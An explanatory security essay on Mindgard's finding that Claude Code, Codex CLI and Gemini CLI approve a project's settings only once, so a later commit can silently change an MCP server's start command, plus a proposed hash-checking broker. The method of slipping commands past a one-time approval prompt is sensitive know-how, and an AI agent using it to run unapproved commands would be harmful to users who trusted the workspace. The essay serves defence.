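Coding agents usually ask the user to approve a project's settings only once, when the user first opens the folder. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, reports that in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a later commit could change the command that starts an MCP server, and the agent would run the new command without asking again. It reports nine other ways for later changes to take effect without new approval in Claude Code, some of which also ran commands.

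Mindgard reported this to all three vendors in February 2026, and none treated it as a vulnerability. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, which the team can control through code review. OpenAI was concerned that users would stop reading the questions if they were asked repeatedly.

Code review helps protect a shared `main` branch, but it doesn't protect Ana when she checks out a branch to review it, because the agent can load the branch's new settings before she has read them. It also doesn't cover settings that an agent has just written in the workspace, as in Pillar's hook finding.

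OpenAI's concern is more convincing, because vendors have often removed prompts that interrupted users. Mindgard answers that these settings rarely change once a project is running, so users would see no prompt in most weeks. It offers no measurements, but a team can check this by counting the changes to its own settings files over the past year. Such prompts also have a precedent. In August 2025, Check Point Research published a flaw in Cursor (CVE-2025-54136), which tied the approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so its command could change without new approval. Cursor fixed the flaw, and VS Code likewise requires users to confirm an MCP server again after its configuration changes, according to its documentation.

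Mindgard proposes storing a hash of the settings and asking again when it differs. Codex already calculates such a fingerprint, so OpenAI would mainly need to use it. A broker could apply the idea like this:

1. When the user approves the project, the broker records a hash of each settings file and of every script those files start. It stores the hashes outside the workspace, where the agent can't change them.
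2. Before it starts a program from the settings, it reads the files again and compares the hashes. Checking only at the start of a session would miss a change that the agent makes during it.
3. If something differs, the broker shows the old and new commands and asks. If the user refuses or isn't there, it doesn't start the program.
4. It takes the command from the text it has just checked, without reading the file a second time, and starts the program in a sandbox.

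Mindgard would also show who committed the change. That can help an honest team work out whom to ask, but Git lets anyone write any name in a commit, so the name beside a command isn't a good reason to approve it.

The difficult part is deciding which files to hash. A settings file may start a script that loads other scripts, and hashing the whole project would trigger a prompt after nearly every edit. The broker can hash the settings files and the scripts they name directly, and rely on the sandbox for the rest. A command that downloads a package by name also needs an exact version and a hash, because otherwise the publisher can change what runs without any change to the settings file.
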